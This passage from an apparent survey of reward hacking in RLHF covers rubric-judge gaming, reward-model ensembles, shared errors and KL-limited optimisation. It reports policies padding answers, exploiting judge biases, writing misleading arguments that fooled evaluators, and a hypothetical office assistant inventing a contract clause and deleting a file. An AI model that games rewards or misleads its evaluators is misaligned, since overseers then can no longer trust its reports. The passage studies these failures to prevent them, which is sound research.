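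Larian and colleagues also show that even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave some reward weights undetermined. Suppose the assistant's true reward depends on whether its answer is accurate and whether it preserves the firm's documents. If the folder is read-only, every attempt preserves every document, so no number of comparisons between attempts can reveal the weight on preservation. That weight starts to matter when the assistant later gains a file editor, but the old data can't determine it.

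The proposed remedy is to choose a varied set of environments first, then collect informative feedback in each that uses little of the budget. With the same total budget, policies trained this way lost less true reward in new environments than policies trained with evenly spread feedback. Lost true reward is a more direct test of gaming than accuracy on new comparisons, though real raters make mistakes and real reward models are not simple weighted sums.

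### What people are asked

A rater who compares two attempts also needs to know what to compare them on. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives an example in which an agent trains inside an inaccurate world model. Two simulated routes through a maze have the same start and goal, but one takes seven moves and the other takes three because an error in the world model lets it pass through a wall. A rater asked which route is better at the task may prefer the short one, and a reward model fitted to that choice would encourage the agent to exploit the error. The same rater may prefer the long route if asked which is more physically realistic.

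This example is an illustration, not an experiment with people, and the paper's own experiments use realism comparisons to repair the world model itself. The method keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces a behaviour's reward with the logarithm of the probability that the world model assigns to it. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 labels raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2% when concentrated where the world model's predictions were least certain, and to 93.2% when spread evenly. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, evenly spread labels made the predictions slightly worse, apparently because the updates overwrote what the world model had already learned. A program that knew the correct answers supplied all the labels, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors, not how far an agent could exploit them.

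The two Atari and robotics studies provide some evidence from real raters. Christiano and colleagues told raters to prefer clips in which a simulated robot called Ant was "standing upright". The robot then learned better from the raters' feedback than from labels produced by a program that knew the true reward.

Instructions worked less well for Ibarz and colleagues, who asked contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. The contractors also rewarded what looked like good technique. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips where the character died, which the game's score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Under the resulting reward models, the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball on purpose to get an easy hit when play restarted. The contractors'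 judgements were sincere, but the reward models trained on them created an incentive that the contractors would presumably have rejected.

The office assistant's developers could ask raters "Which report is more useful?" and, separately, "Did the assistant leave the documents as it found them?" A rater who could see the file log might prefer the report written after the deletion but would answer no to the second question.

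### Smaller parts, steps and critiques

A person's choice between two whole attempts conveys very little about why one is better. After reviewing 141 papers, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that developers should use a much wider range of feedback. They also describe a tension in every form of feedback between people's wish to express themselves freely and the software's need to turn what they express into a training signal.

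Raters could label parts of an answer, which Wu and colleagues call fine-grained human feedback. A rater could mark as false the sentence that cites clause 14.2. If raters only compare whole reports, the reward model has to infer which sentence lowered a report's ranking. Labels on the text would still miss the deleted amendment, because the report never mentions it. To catch the deletion, raters would have to label the steps in the file log.

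Raters also have less context when they judge smaller parts. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. With very short clips, raters spent much of their time working out what was happening. Similarly, a single file operation may look harmless to someone who hasn't read the question the assistant was answering.

Judging each step also creates new ways to earn reward. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded their policy partly for the share of correct steps, it padded its solutions with trivial steps. A language model labelled the steps, but perfectly accurate human labels would have left the same incentive, because the trivial steps were correct.

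People can also write critiques or use a language model to find faults. Models can also help by breaking a task into easier questions, generating test cases or debating each other. When Wen and colleagues reviewed these methods in 2024, they noted that most had not been tested on subtle, misleading errors, and named a 2022 study of critiques by Saunders and colleagues as the exception. A method can help raters catch ordinary mistakes and still fail on mistakes that training has made persuasive, so a general gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the method prevents gaming.

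### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad question with a list of narrow ones. Each criterion has a weight, and in current systems a language model usually decides whether an answer meets it. The score is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

For the office assistant, a rubric might give 5 points for the correct notice period, 3 for citing a clause and 2 for mentioning any conflict between documents. A report that gives the wrong period and cites the invented clause 14.2 would score 0.3 (3 of 10 points) if the judge didn't check that the clause exists, and 0 if it did. Like the judges of computer-using agents, this judge may never have been trained on human comparisons.

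Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways rubric-based rewards can fail. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer medical and scientific questions, with its answers scored by either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models then assessed the same answers with the same rubrics.

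To track gaming over time, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had marked as unmet for an answer 25 training iterations earlier but now marked as met. They calculated the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
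| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

Before training, a majority of the panel was enough to count an error, so the last two columns use slightly different standards, but the contrast is still large. The weak judge wrongly credited about one medical criterion in ten at the start, while late in training nearly two-thirds of the new credit it gave was undeserved. An ordinary accuracy test would have badly underestimated the problem.

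The weak judge also led to worse answers on HealthBench, a separate medical test. The score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with the stronger judge it was still rising at the end of training. Increasing the trained model to 14 billion or 32 billion parameters did not change the pattern of undeserved credit.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. If one of the office assistant's criteria asked for both the notice period and the amendment that sets it, a judge might accept a report containing only the period. Splitting that criterion in two would remove this way to pass with a partial answer.

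Training with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did not fix gaps in the rubrics. Judges using the rubric still preferred the new answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The new answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in these datasets gave credit for something desirable and none deducted credit for a fault, so a longer answer with more claims had more chances to earn credit and little risk of losing it. Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis with correlational support. Their reference judges were also models, but they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

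Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added errors to the judge's scores, so they knew exactly what the policy could exploit. They added 0.5 to a language model's ordinary rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen quirk. The four quirks were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular layout. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of tasks, one about following instructions and one about health, with one quirk in each run.

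The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. To explain the timing, the researchers calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps, before any gaming began. A value above 1 means the quirk was more common in answers that did the task well than in answers that did it badly.

| Tasks | Rewarded quirk | Odds ratio | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
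| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each set of tasks, the quirks that most often accompanied good answers took over first, though three runs per set is a small sample. This is likely because training for good answers also reinforces whatever tends to come with them. In the two runs without gaming, the rewarded quirk was probably too rare for the policy to find in the time available.

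Exploits spread faster when the model could produce them easily. When asked directly, the model produced the required layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other quirks, and the layout spread unusually slowly whatever the size of the bonus. A tool that automatically produced a difficult but over-rewarded layout could therefore make that exploit spread faster.

The model sometimes improved despite gaming the reward. Its HealthBench score began at 42.8 and reached 47.4 after training without a bonus. With a bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1, but with a bonus for certain words it rose to 44.4. A developer who checked only whether training had improved the model would have missed the gaming in the second case. The "clean" score behind these experiments came from a language model, and Wang and colleagues chose a large bonus, so the results do not show how often a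 natural bias would be strong enough to exploit.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to test whether a change to a rubric has reduced gaming. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers to unfamiliar questions. The researchers track how many criteria the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects. They also track the training score, because a change that only slowed learning would otherwise appear to reduce gaming.

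### When raters learn the wrong lesson

All these methods need someone, at some point, who can recognise bad behaviour. Wen and colleagues trained a model to argue for answers about a long passage, and their experiment shows how training can weaken that ability. They hired 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and sampled 250 questions. Three to five people with no time limit had already established the correct answers, so the researchers could identify every wrong decision the evaluators made.

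Before the model's training, evaluators picked the wrong one of the two answers 42.9% of the time. After it had trained against the reward model fitted to this task, they chose wrongly 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. With the reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences, the error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. Individual error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the first case and 76% in the second, so the higher averages were not due to just a few people.

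If developers had added the decisions of the group that was wrong 58.5% of the time to the reward model's training data, most of the new labels would have been wrong, and further rounds of feedback could have reinforced the misleading arguments. Hiring more raters would not necessarily help. If three raters each had that error rate, independently and on every kind of question, their majority vote would be wrong 62.6% of the time.

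Checking quotations would catch only some of the misleading arguments, because the trained model both invented evidence and picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. Its arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily.

In the programming experiment, which used a programmed score, the trained model's programs became harder to read. Evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's clearer attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but it usually failed the first test an evaluator tried.

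A control experiment suggests that the training score was the cause. Rewarding the model for actual correctness instead improved its answers, and its remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often. Developers can use this remedy when they already know or can compute the answers, but those tasks least need a learned reward model.

The researchers also tried to detect misleading answers from the model's internal activity. This kind of detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than guessing on the models in this experiment, which had learned to mislead without anyone intending it.

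Later work has provided more evidence of the problem than of ways to fix it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, the training also made four kinds of misleading language more common, including unverified claims and true statements that give a false impression.

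Wen and colleagues did not test whether more time, greater expertise or labels on parts of an answer would protect evaluators. For the office assistant, letting raters check each report against the saved copy of the folder would protect them most directly. The developers could also include some questions whose answers they already know. If raters approved more wrong answers to those questions as training went on, the developers would have reason to stop training the reward model on the raters' new judgements.

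## Combining several reward models

More human judgements make a reward model more accurate, but a wide search can still find the mistakes that remain. Developers can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. If the models make different mistakes, a behaviour that gets an undeservedly high score from one will usually get a lower score from the others.

### Why separately trained models make different mistakes

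Many settings of a reward model's parameters fit the human comparisons about equally well but give very different scores to behaviour unlike anything people compared. Training arrives at one of these settings partly by chance, depending on the network's random initial parameters and the order of the training examples.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models diverge when they differ only in their random seeds. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they pretrained five language models with different seeds, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text that each model read. They then fine-tuned each language model five times as a reward model, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

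On new comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reward models that shared their pretraining were more alike and tended to overrate the same summaries.

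### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose an ensemble has J members, and R₁ to R_J are the scores they give to one behaviour. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

mean score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_J) / J

lowest score = the smallest of R₁, R₂, …, R_J

penalised score = mean score − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, so the penalty grows as the members disagree more. Developers choose λ, the strength of the penalty. The table shows the rules applied to the office assistant, with five reward models and λ = 0.5, the value that worked best when Coste and colleagues used best-of-n selection.

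| Report | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report of the 90-day term | 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.3 | 1.50 | 1.3 | 1.49 |
| Forged clause, if one member overrates it | 1.0, 0.8, 5.2, 0.9, 1.1 | 1.80 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| Forged clause, if all members overrate it | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

When one member overrates the forgery, that member's score of 5.2 raises the forgery's mean above the honest report's, so the mean selects the forgery. The other two rules select the honest report. When all five members overrate the forgery, every rule selects it. The choice of λ also matters, because with λ = 0.1 the forgery that only one member overrates would beat the honest report by 1.51 to 1.50.

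The cautious rules can also reject good work. Suppose the assistant writes a useful script that lists the notice period in every contract, and the members score its report at 3.0, 2.8, 3.1, 0.9 and 2.9. The lowest-score rule ranks this report below the ordinary honest one because one member scores it too low, but its penalised score of 2.20 still puts it first.

All three rules need scores on a common scale. Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, one model could score every answer ten points lower than the others and still fit the comparisons equally well. That model would always supply the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with an extra training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

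### The first experiments with language models

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of answers from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and they trained smaller reward models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then check whether the large reward model's score, their stand-in for true quality, fell as optimisation continued. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. Each ensemble had five reward models fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds.

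The main best-of-n experiment used the 44-million-parameter reward models to select from up to 12,500 answers. All three rules gave final quality scores up to about 30% higher than a single reward model, or about 75% higher with noisy labels. There was no overoptimisation with the lowest score or the penalised score, but there was with the mean when the labels were noisy.

Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) removed it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which made the final policy noticeably worse. With noisy labels, disagreement among the ensemble's members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% when it trained on the penalised score. The policy trained on the mean had apparently moved towards answers that individual members overrated.

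Adding a fourth reward model to an ensemble of three improved results noticeably, but adding a fifth usually made little difference. Ensembles helped at every reward model size and training set size that Coste and colleagues tried, so developers can combine ensembles with larger models and more data.

Randomly reversed labels are a fairly mild problem, however, because they don't favour any particular kind of answer. The office assistant's raters never opened the folder, so they would consistently prefer a report with a precise but invented citation. Every reward model trained on their comparisons could learn that preference.

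Eisenstein and colleagues trained on real human preferences for two of their three tasks, and their results were less encouraging. They compared ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In one test, they used 3-billion-parameter reward models to select Reddit summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the selected summaries with ordinary ones. The larger model scored the selected summary higher 90% of the time when the ensemble averaged the scores of members with different pretraining, 87.3% when the members shared pretraining, and 85.3% when a single reward model was used.

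Under reinforcement learning, the score from the larger model sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models. It was also frequent with ensembles whose members shared pretraining, but with ensembles whose members were pretrained differently, it happened only when the reward models were the smallest size. These results may overstate how well the ensembles work, because the larger model had learned from the same human comparisons. The researchers found more overoptimisation when they used a separate language model as the judge.

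The two studies disagree about how much cautious rules, such as taking the lowest score, improve on the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually did about as well as any other rule and that the lowest score was generally worse. Their penalised rule, which subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance, beat the mean only slightly, and only with smaller reward models on the Reddit task. Coste and colleagues found that cautious rules helped most when labels were noisy and reward models were small. Such rules may therefore be most useful when individual members often make large mistakes that the others don't share.

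Eisenstein and colleagues also found five changes in behaviour that the ensembles did not prevent. About half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Combining the scores did not help because every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes.

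### How shared errors limit an ensemble

A mistake that all members make on the same behaviour is a shared error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much averaging can help when errors overlap. Suppose each member's error has a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The ensemble's error is the sum of the J errors divided by J. The variance of the sum contains J individual variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives

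variance of the mean error = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

As J grows, 1/J shrinks towards zero but ρ(J − 1)/J approaches ρ. If σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, an ensemble of five has a variance of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.60, and an ensemble of twenty has 0.05 + 0.475 = 0.525. Adding more members can't bring it below 0.5. If the errors were independent, an ensemble of five would have a variance of 0.20.

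A search for the highest score favours behaviours with large positive errors, so the variance limits how misleading the winning score can be. If v is the variance of the mean error and the system tries K behaviours, Afrin and Shihab show that

expected overstatement of the winner ≤ √(2v ln K)

This leaves out any constant that the ensemble adds to the score of every answer to the same question, because such a constant doesn't affect which answer scores highest. The bound also assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v.

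The proof starts from the fact that, for any positive number t, the largest of K errors is at most 1/t times the logarithm of the sum of exp(t × error) over all K. Under the assumption about large errors, each exponential has an expected value of at most exp(t²v/2). The expected largest error is therefore at most (ln K)/t + tv/2. This is smallest when t = √(2 ln K / v), which gives the bound.

| Ensemble (σ = 1) | Variance of the mean error | Bound on overstatement at K = 1,000 |
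|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 | 3.72 |
| Five models, ρ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 2.88 |
| Twenty models, ρ = 0.5 | 0.525 | 2.69 |
| Five models, ρ = 0 | 0.20 | 1.66 |

Going from five correlated models to twenty lowers the bound by less than 7%, and searching about 2,700 behaviours instead of 1,000 cancels that gain. Making the errors of the original five models independent lowers the bound by 42%. Developers with more compute may therefore gain more from varying the models' pretraining or data than from adding near-copies.

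The bound does not cover rare, very large mistakes like the one-in-10,000 false positives in the earlier example. If all the combined models share such a mistake, a wide search will find it no matter how small the ordinary variance is.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if a proxy is close to the true reward on the starting policy's outputs, gains from optimising the proxy carry over to the true reward. It also derives how quickly an average of reward models from different training runs converges. But averaging removes only the differences between runs, so a mistake that nearly every run makes would remain.

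### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Members that make different mistakes disagree, so it is tempting to treat agreement as a sign of safety. To see why this fails, suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of one another. Then

variance of the mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for one behaviour. The shared part appears only in the first formula, because it moves every score by the same amount.

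For the five members with ρ = 0.5, Var(c) and Var(u) are both 0.5, so the mean error has a variance of 0.60 and expected disagreement is 0.4. Five independent members are more reliable, with a mean-error variance of 0.20, even though their expected disagreement is twice as high, at 0.8.

Without further assumptions, no analysis of the scores can detect an error that every member of the ensemble shares. If all five members score a report at 2.0, the report might deserve 2.0, or it might deserve −2.0 and every member might overrate it by 4. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result by adding an amount to a behaviour's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error, which leaves the scores unchanged.

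Developers need evidence from outside the ensemble to find an error that its members share. A lawyer could read the contract, or a program could check whether clause 14.2 exists. A stronger judge model is cheaper than a lawyer, but it also makes errors. If the judge's errors are independent of the members' errors, they are indistinguishable from an error that all members share, so the ensemble seems worse than it is. Afrin and Shihab show that a second outside check can correct for this if the two checks' errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. But if the judge makes the same mistake as the members, comparing their outputs won't reveal it. This may be why Eisenstein and colleagues' study detected less overoptimisation with the larger reward model than with the separate judge.

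Disagreement can still flag a behaviour that only one or two members overrate, which is why the penalised score uses it. Disagreement may be less useful for deciding which examples people should label next. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing at random. The members in that study all came from one pretrained language model, which may have made them too similar.

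### How much real judges have in common

Afrin and Shihab express the overlap as an effective number of independent members:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between members' errors is ρ = 0.5, an ensemble of five reward models is worth about 1.7 independent ones, and an ensemble of twenty is worth about 1.9. In one test, four real reward models from three model families were worth about 1.5. That test used another learned reward model as the reference for measuring errors, and the reference's own errors could have made the four models' errors look more correlated than they were.

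A second test avoided that difficulty by using school mathematics problems with known answers. Five reward models scored 32 attempts at each of 120 problems. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct attempt for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single model and 10.8% for both the lowest score and the penalised score. The differences between the mean and the other rules could all be due to chance. Across all possible panels, using five models instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

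At least one attempt was correct for about 37% of the problems, so every rule missed most of the available successes. The language model that wrote the attempts was very weak, solving a problem only 3% of the time. The test also used just one task and a small search. A pilot that trained a policy had only three runs per condition and was inconclusive.

General language models that act as judges also share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges' choices between pairs of answers with trusted labels. Ten judges built from five open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three much more accurate models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.4. Using judges from different companies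 therefore does not ensure independent errors.

Adding a second version of one judge, trained with a different seed, raised the effective number by only 0.11. Mixing six leading models with five weaker ones raised it from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. Independence gained by adding inaccurate judges is of limited value. Hossain and colleagues did not train a policy against any of these groups, and training could change which errors matter.

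*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a policy to solve mathematics problems using a combined reward from several language models. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but the late collapse in accuracy was the same.

Shared errors can also teach a policy to avoid good behaviour. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. Strict judges rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve such answers in the training data. After training,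 the models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had previously known, on questions not used in training.

In these errors, the judges had rejected correct answers, so the models had not gained an undeserved high score. But voting failed because the judges tended to make the same errors, which is also why it fails against gaming. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the three other judges also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

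### Cheaper ensembles and discounts for uncertainty

Every model in an ensemble has to score each behaviour. Fu and Xue (2026) found in *UMM-RM* that four reward models with 1.1 billion parameters each took about four times as long as one, both to train and to produce scores. Developers can reduce the computation through weight averaging, which means averaging the parameters of several reward models and using the result as a single model.

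Fu and Xue's method copies parts of one language model to create eight components, called experts. One expert is always active, and the software selects which of the other seven to use for each piece of text. After training on human preferences, the method merges the experts into a single reward model. Training takes about twice as long as it does for an ordinary reward model, but the merged model takes no longer to produce a score.

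They trained policies against several versions of the merged model and against ensembles using the mean, the lowest score and the penalised score. They also tested weight averaging with three reward models. The versions that used four or six of the seven optional experts at a time generally led to higher quality, measured with a larger reward model, than all of these alternatives. Quality still declined after its peak, though less than with an ordinary reward model.

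When a separate language model compared the final answers, the differences were smaller. Against the mean ensemble, the six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. Fu and Xue tested only small and medium-sized models. Their larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it could have missed errors it shared with them.

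Another approach gives less weight to rewards that seem uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores an action as

adjusted score = μ / [1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)]

Here μ is an ensemble's average estimate of the action's long-run value, σ_m is the standard deviation of those estimates, and σ_h is the standard deviation of several annotators' ratings. λ, α and β control how strong the discount is. The ensemble's members estimate total future reward, so they are not reward models in the usual sense. The formula suits only positive values of μ. If μ is −2, doubling the denominator raises the score to −1, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better.

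In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, an agent could move in four directions towards a goal worth 10, but three trap squares also gave reward. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard agent visited the traps about 4,290 times, and the agent with discounting visited them 274 times, 93.6% fewer. Average reward fell from 165.9 to 1.2. Much of that fall reflects the lost trap rewards, but an average of 1.2 suggests that the agent also often failed to reach the goal, unless moving around the grid reduced its reward.

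The annotators in this experiment were simulated. The method also assumes that larger reward errors come with greater uncertainty, which fails when ensemble members share an error. If the formula used the office assistant's reward scores, with λ = 0.5, α = 1 and no disagreement among annotators, the forged clause that one member overrates would score 0.92, the honest report 1.39, and the forgery that all members overrate 1.93, the highest of the three.

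### When the agent gains an action that no member has seen

Suppose the developers train five reward models before the office assistant can edit files, then give it a file editor. Whether the ensemble helps depends on how the models extrapolate to file edits. If they score the new behaviour very differently, a cautious rule for combining their scores will discourage it. That would protect against deletions, but it could also stop the assistant from using the editor for legitimate work. If the models all overrate the new behaviour, the ensemble will give no warning.

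Eisenstein and colleagues give a reason to expect the second outcome at least some of the time. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between good and bad in their training data, but they tend to underestimate it for examples far from that data. Reinforcement learning can push a policy into regions where all the ensemble's members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

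If the reward models are given only the final report, which looks familiar, their scores would not even disagree about the deleted amendment, so a hundred such models would do no better than one.

The experiments by Coste, Eisenstein and their colleagues did not test ensembles on agents that gain new actions. Their policies changed what they wrote during training but gained no new tools, and Singha's agent had the same four moves throughout. A direct test would be to freeze a reward-model ensemble trained without file-editing examples, train one agent against it with a file editor and another without, and compare how often informed people reject each agent's highest-scoring work.

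In the meantime, developers could give the members different evidence. Four could read only the report, and the fifth could also read the copy of the folder saved before the task. Suppose the fifth gives the report written after the deletion a score of 0 and the others give it 2.0. The mean is 1.6, above the honest report's 1.5, so averaging would select the deletion. The lowest score is 0 and the penalised score is 1.28, so either cautious rule would select the honest report.

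## Limiting how far the agent is optimised against the reward model

Even a conservative ensemble of reward models makes mistakes that enough optimisation can exploit, so developers also limit the optimisation. They can stop training early, penalise the agent for moving away from its starting policy, keep it close to behaviour covered by the reward model's training data, or stop it from setting up rewards several steps ahead. The usual penalty depends only on how much the probabilities of the agent's actions change, not on their effects, so it gives less protection once a single action can delete a file.

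### Measuring distance from the starting policy

Developers usually measure this distance with the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler). If a reference policy produces output y with probability π₀(y) and the trained policy produces it with probability π(y), then

KL = sum over y of π(y) × ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The unit is the nat. If the reference policy uses two wordings equally often and training shifts them to 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. With a KL penalty, training maximises

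average score − c × KL

where c is the charge per nat.

Best-of-n selection also has a KL divergence, because the outputs it selects differ from the policy's ordinary ones. Rank the policy's outputs by score, and let v be an output's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Ordinary outputs fall evenly across v, while the best of n has probability density nvⁿ⁻¹. Putting both into the KL formula gives

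KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 3.62 nats for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. The formula is exact when outputs never repeat or tie, and is otherwise an upper bound. For example, an assistant with ten equally likely canned answers cannot move more than ln 10, or 2.30 nats, however large n is. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a bound that uses each output's own probability, which gives 2.30 here.

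### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as this distance grows. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each one and checked the results with the gold model.

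The gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two curves fitted well:

best-of-n: gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α determines how quickly quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly further optimisation reduces it. The researchers found these formulas by trying several, but they chose the best-of-n formula using only data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

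The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats or about n = 1,400, and the gain is 1.25. At n = 60,000 the gain has fallen to about 1.16, although the score used for selection is still rising.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality held up better under optimisation. More data also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference.

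A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It ended the rise sooner, but the gold score at any given KL distance was no better than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of improvement or damage, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

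Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was nearly the same. This seems to conflict with the claim that more capable agents always game more, and with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks often did worse on the true reward.

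The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Pan and colleagues trained their agents from scratch, and only the larger networks learned certain strategies. Gao and colleagues started with language models that could already write well. They tested only two sizes, and both could take the same action, writing an answer. They also expected their curves to stop fitting if a policy became capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model.

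Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, but over-optimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak moves with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model answers as having independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. If people make M comparisons, and a share p of all answers is relevant to a new question, then

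gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 × min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. With p = 0.01, 5,000 comparisons can support about 4.6 nats of optimisation and 50,000 can support about 6.9. Ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats and raises the largest possible gain by about 22%.

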